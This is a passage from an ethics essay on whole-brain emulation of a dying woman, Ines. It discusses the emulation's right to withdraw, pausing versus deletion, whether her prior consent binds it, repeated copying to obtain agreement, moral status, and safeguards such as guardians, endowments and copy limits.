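If the emulation can understand its situation and tell people what it wants, it is the obvious one to ask about continuing. But the operator controls the power supply, and the emulation can't leave because it depends on the operator's computers for everything, including its ability to complain. Sandberg observed that anyone with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation, so its personal security would depend on computer security.

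Withdrawing could mean at least two things. The emulation might want to leave the experiments but go on living, like the many implant participants who want to leave a study but keep the device. Someone would then have to keep running it for its own sake. Or it might want to stop running altogether, and then it matters how the operator shuts it down.

| | What happens | Whether anyone can undo it | What copies change |
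|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The program stops, and the operator saves its exact state | Yes, while the file and suitable hardware last | Other copies keep running |
| Deleting | The operator erases the saved state | No, if it was the only copy | An older copy lacks everything that has happened since |
| Continuing to run | Any experience goes on, good or bad | The operator can stop it later but can't undo the experience | Each copy develops its own memories and wishes |

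A paused emulation presumably experiences nothing, so it would not suffer, but it could still lose a great deal. If the operator restarted Ines after 50 years, the children she had hoped to see again might be dead. An indefinite pause may also amount to deletion if nobody has a duty to end it.

Doctors would normally give a person who asked to die some time to reconsider, but this is difficult with an emulation that asks for deletion. It can't reconsider while paused, and while running it would have to endure whatever it wants to escape. One option is to pause it immediately, look for a fault, and restart it for short conversations on different days. If it keeps asking for deletion and seems to understand the choice, the case for deletion becomes strong. This proposal is also an inference, and it resembles the way doctors switched off a Dutch patient's stimulator to ask him what he wanted.

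Copies create a problem that no implant trial has. If one copy refuses an experiment, the operator could start another copy and ask again. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of agreeing, perhaps because the researchers phrase the request slightly differently each time. The chance of at least one of *n* copies agreeing is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65% for ten copies and 88% for 20. An agreement obtained this way would be worthless as evidence of what Ines wanted. Researchers would have to record every request and refusal, and treat repeated asking as a form of pressure.

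Deleting a copy is also harder to judge than deleting the only emulation. If the copy has run for only a second, deleting it destroys almost nothing that another copy doesn't have. After a year, it has its own friendships and plans, and may not be consoled that a backup from a year earlier survives.

### Whether the original person's consent can bind the emulation

Before she died, Ines might have signed a form agreeing to ten years of experiments on her emulation. There is a simple argument that the form could not hold the emulation to this:

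1. Consent covers what happens to the person who gives it, unless that person has authority to decide for someone else.
2. The emulation is either Ines or someone else.
3. If it is someone else, Ines had at most the authority of a parent or guardian, which ends when the emulation can decide for itself.
4. If it is Ines, she can change her mind, like any competent participant in research.

So the emulation may refuse to continue in either case. The argument assumes that the emulation has interests and can make decisions. It also leaves open whether anyone should start the emulation, and the main theories of personal identity imply different answers to that question.

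On the psychological-continuity view, Ines survives if her memories, character and intentions carry on in the right way, whether in a brain or a computer. Hayworth (2010) holds this view in *Killed by bad philosophy* and calls preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". If he is right, starting the emulation is like waking a patient after an operation she agreed to. Her old consent justifies waking her, but it gives nobody the right to keep her in the experiment, for the same reason that an implant user's earlier promise doesn't bind her later self.

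Continuity comes in degrees, though, and depends partly on the quality of the emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that software which misses connections in a scan could erase or distort memories. They also expect companies to offer cheaper and more expensive versions. If the cheaper version of Ines has lost her memories of the last ten years, it won't remember signing anything, and it would be strange to tell it that it had agreed. A generic emulation would have no single original. The people whose brains went into it might have consented to the use of their tissue, but none of them could have consented as the emulation's earlier self.

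The philosopher Eric Olson has defended the biological view, according to which each of us is a living human organism. Ines's organism died in Oregon, so on this view the emulation is a new being that only seems to remember her life. Her consent covered the use of her body and data, but the emulation itself has not agreed to anything.

That doesn't prove creating it was wrong, because no child agrees to be born either. But if we compare it to a child, its creators owe it care, and we don't let parents sign a newborn up for ten years of risky experiments. Ines should also hear, before she drinks the medicine, that if this view is correct, she will never wake up, however good the emulation is. A company that describes revival as her own survival leaves out that serious possibility.

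Branching causes trouble for both views, but especially for the psychological one. If an operator starts two emulations from the same scan, both remember being Ines. They can't both be her, since they are two individuals who will soon disagree. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity matters less than we think, and that the important thing is continuity, which both copies have. Robert Nozick thought a person continues only as their closest successor, so if two emulations are equally close, nobody is Ines.

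It would be absurd if an emulation lost its right to refuse because someone started a second copy in another building. Parfit's approach is more useful here. Each copy is equally connected to the original consent, and neither can consent for the other. So if one copy agrees to an experiment, the researchers may run it only on that copy.

A defender of the form could reply that Ines might have had good reasons to bind her successor. She might have written, "If it begs you to stop in the first hour, carry on, because it will only be confused." Confusion is likely at first, but the operator can respond by pausing the emulation and investigating, without forcing it to go through more. Her instruction could reasonably justify delaying a deletion, but not continuing to run an emulation that is clearly in distress.

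### How much to assume about an emulation's mind

All this matters much less if emulations feel nothing. In 2014, Sandberg proposed assuming the most, which means treating an emulation as if it could have the same mental properties as the original. An emulated mouse or person would get the care we owe a biological one. He reasoned that being kind to an unfeeling program is a less serious mistake than being cruel to a being that can suffer.

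The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has pointed out that giving machines full rights could require people to make real sacrifices, possibly for machines with no inner life. He and Mara Garza suggested avoiding the creation of systems whose moral status is doubtful. Thomas Metzinger went further in 2021 and called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

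Sandberg's rule seems workable for one emulation in a laboratory, where caution means a slower experiment. With a million copies, treating each as a person could take enormous resources, and Schwitzgebel's objection becomes much stronger. A ban would avoid these risks, but we would lose whatever emulations could teach us about disease, and people like Ines would lose their only hope. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* takes a middle position, supporting the research but calling for questions of identity, moral status and responsibility to be settled before the technology matures. It also covers fair access and safety oversight.

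### Safeguards for a first emulation

Schons proposes working up from animals with fewer than a million neurons to mice and then humans. His reasons are scientific, and treating this sequence as an ethical condition is an inference. The sequence would help because researchers could correct faults before causing them in a person, as happened with the runaway activity in the fly model. Animal work has limits, since a mouse can't report that its memories feel wrong. If Sandberg is right, the emulated mice also need protection.

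Linssen and Koene propose a minimum set of standard tests of fidelity, which would compare an emulation with the original person across many skills. Carboncopies adds that testers should look inside the model to see whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as living ones. Ines would have to take the tests before she died, and she may not want to take them while she is dying.

Researchers would have to test for distress separately, and they could only infer it. An emulation that perfectly reproduced Ines's last weeks might also reproduce her pain. Researchers could look for the patterns that accompany pain and panic in living brains, and run the emulation for only a few seconds at a time until they know what those patterns look like. They couldn't assume that a quiet emulation was content, because it might be unable to signal distress.

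For that reason, the emulation should have a working way to refuse before any experiment begins. This recommendation is also an inference. Speech alone is not enough, because a language model that tidied up an emulation's speech could turn noise into "Yes, I'm happy to continue", just as Carboncopies showed that a pre-programmed body can turn noise into walking. Researchers should first check that the emulation can answer questions whose answers only Ines knew, and that it can say no as easily as yes. If they can't establish this, they should pause rather than treat silence as agreement.

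An independent guardian could act for the emulation until it can act for itself. This proposal is an inference from the advocates discussed for enhancement volunteers, though Carboncopies has proposed oversight in general terms. The guardian would need the power to order a pause without the operator's permission, and funding that the operator can't cut off. Deletion should need more than one person's approval, because a guardian can make mistakes. Once the emulation is competent, the guardian should not be able to overrule its refusal.

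Somebody also has to pay for the computers, and an operator's bankruptcy would be a worse problem here than for implant users. Schons estimates that a human brain model with the simplest neurons would need 20,000 specialised chips, which would cost about $350 million a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. Under Nectome's rule that an endowment should be 100 times the annual cost, that would require $35 billion. Storing 3 petabytes for a paused emulation would cost $180,000 a year, at an assumed $5 per terabyte a month.

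Those prices will probably fall a long way before anyone needs to pay them, but the gap between them suggests a two-part fund. This idea is an inference from the escrow proposed for implants. The operator would set aside enough to run the emulation for an agreed period, and a permanent endowment would cover the cost of keeping it paused. If the company failed, the emulation would stop but not be deleted. It might never start again, and Ines should know that before she signs.

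Limits on copying are an inference too, partly from Sandberg's warning about secret copies. The simplest rule for early research would be to run one emulation per person and start a second only if the first agrees. The operator would still need backups, because a disk failure could otherwise kill the emulated person. An outside body could hold encrypted backups so that the operator could not start one alone. These measures would not stop a thief who had already taken an unencrypted copy from running it, even if the emulation in the laboratory refused.
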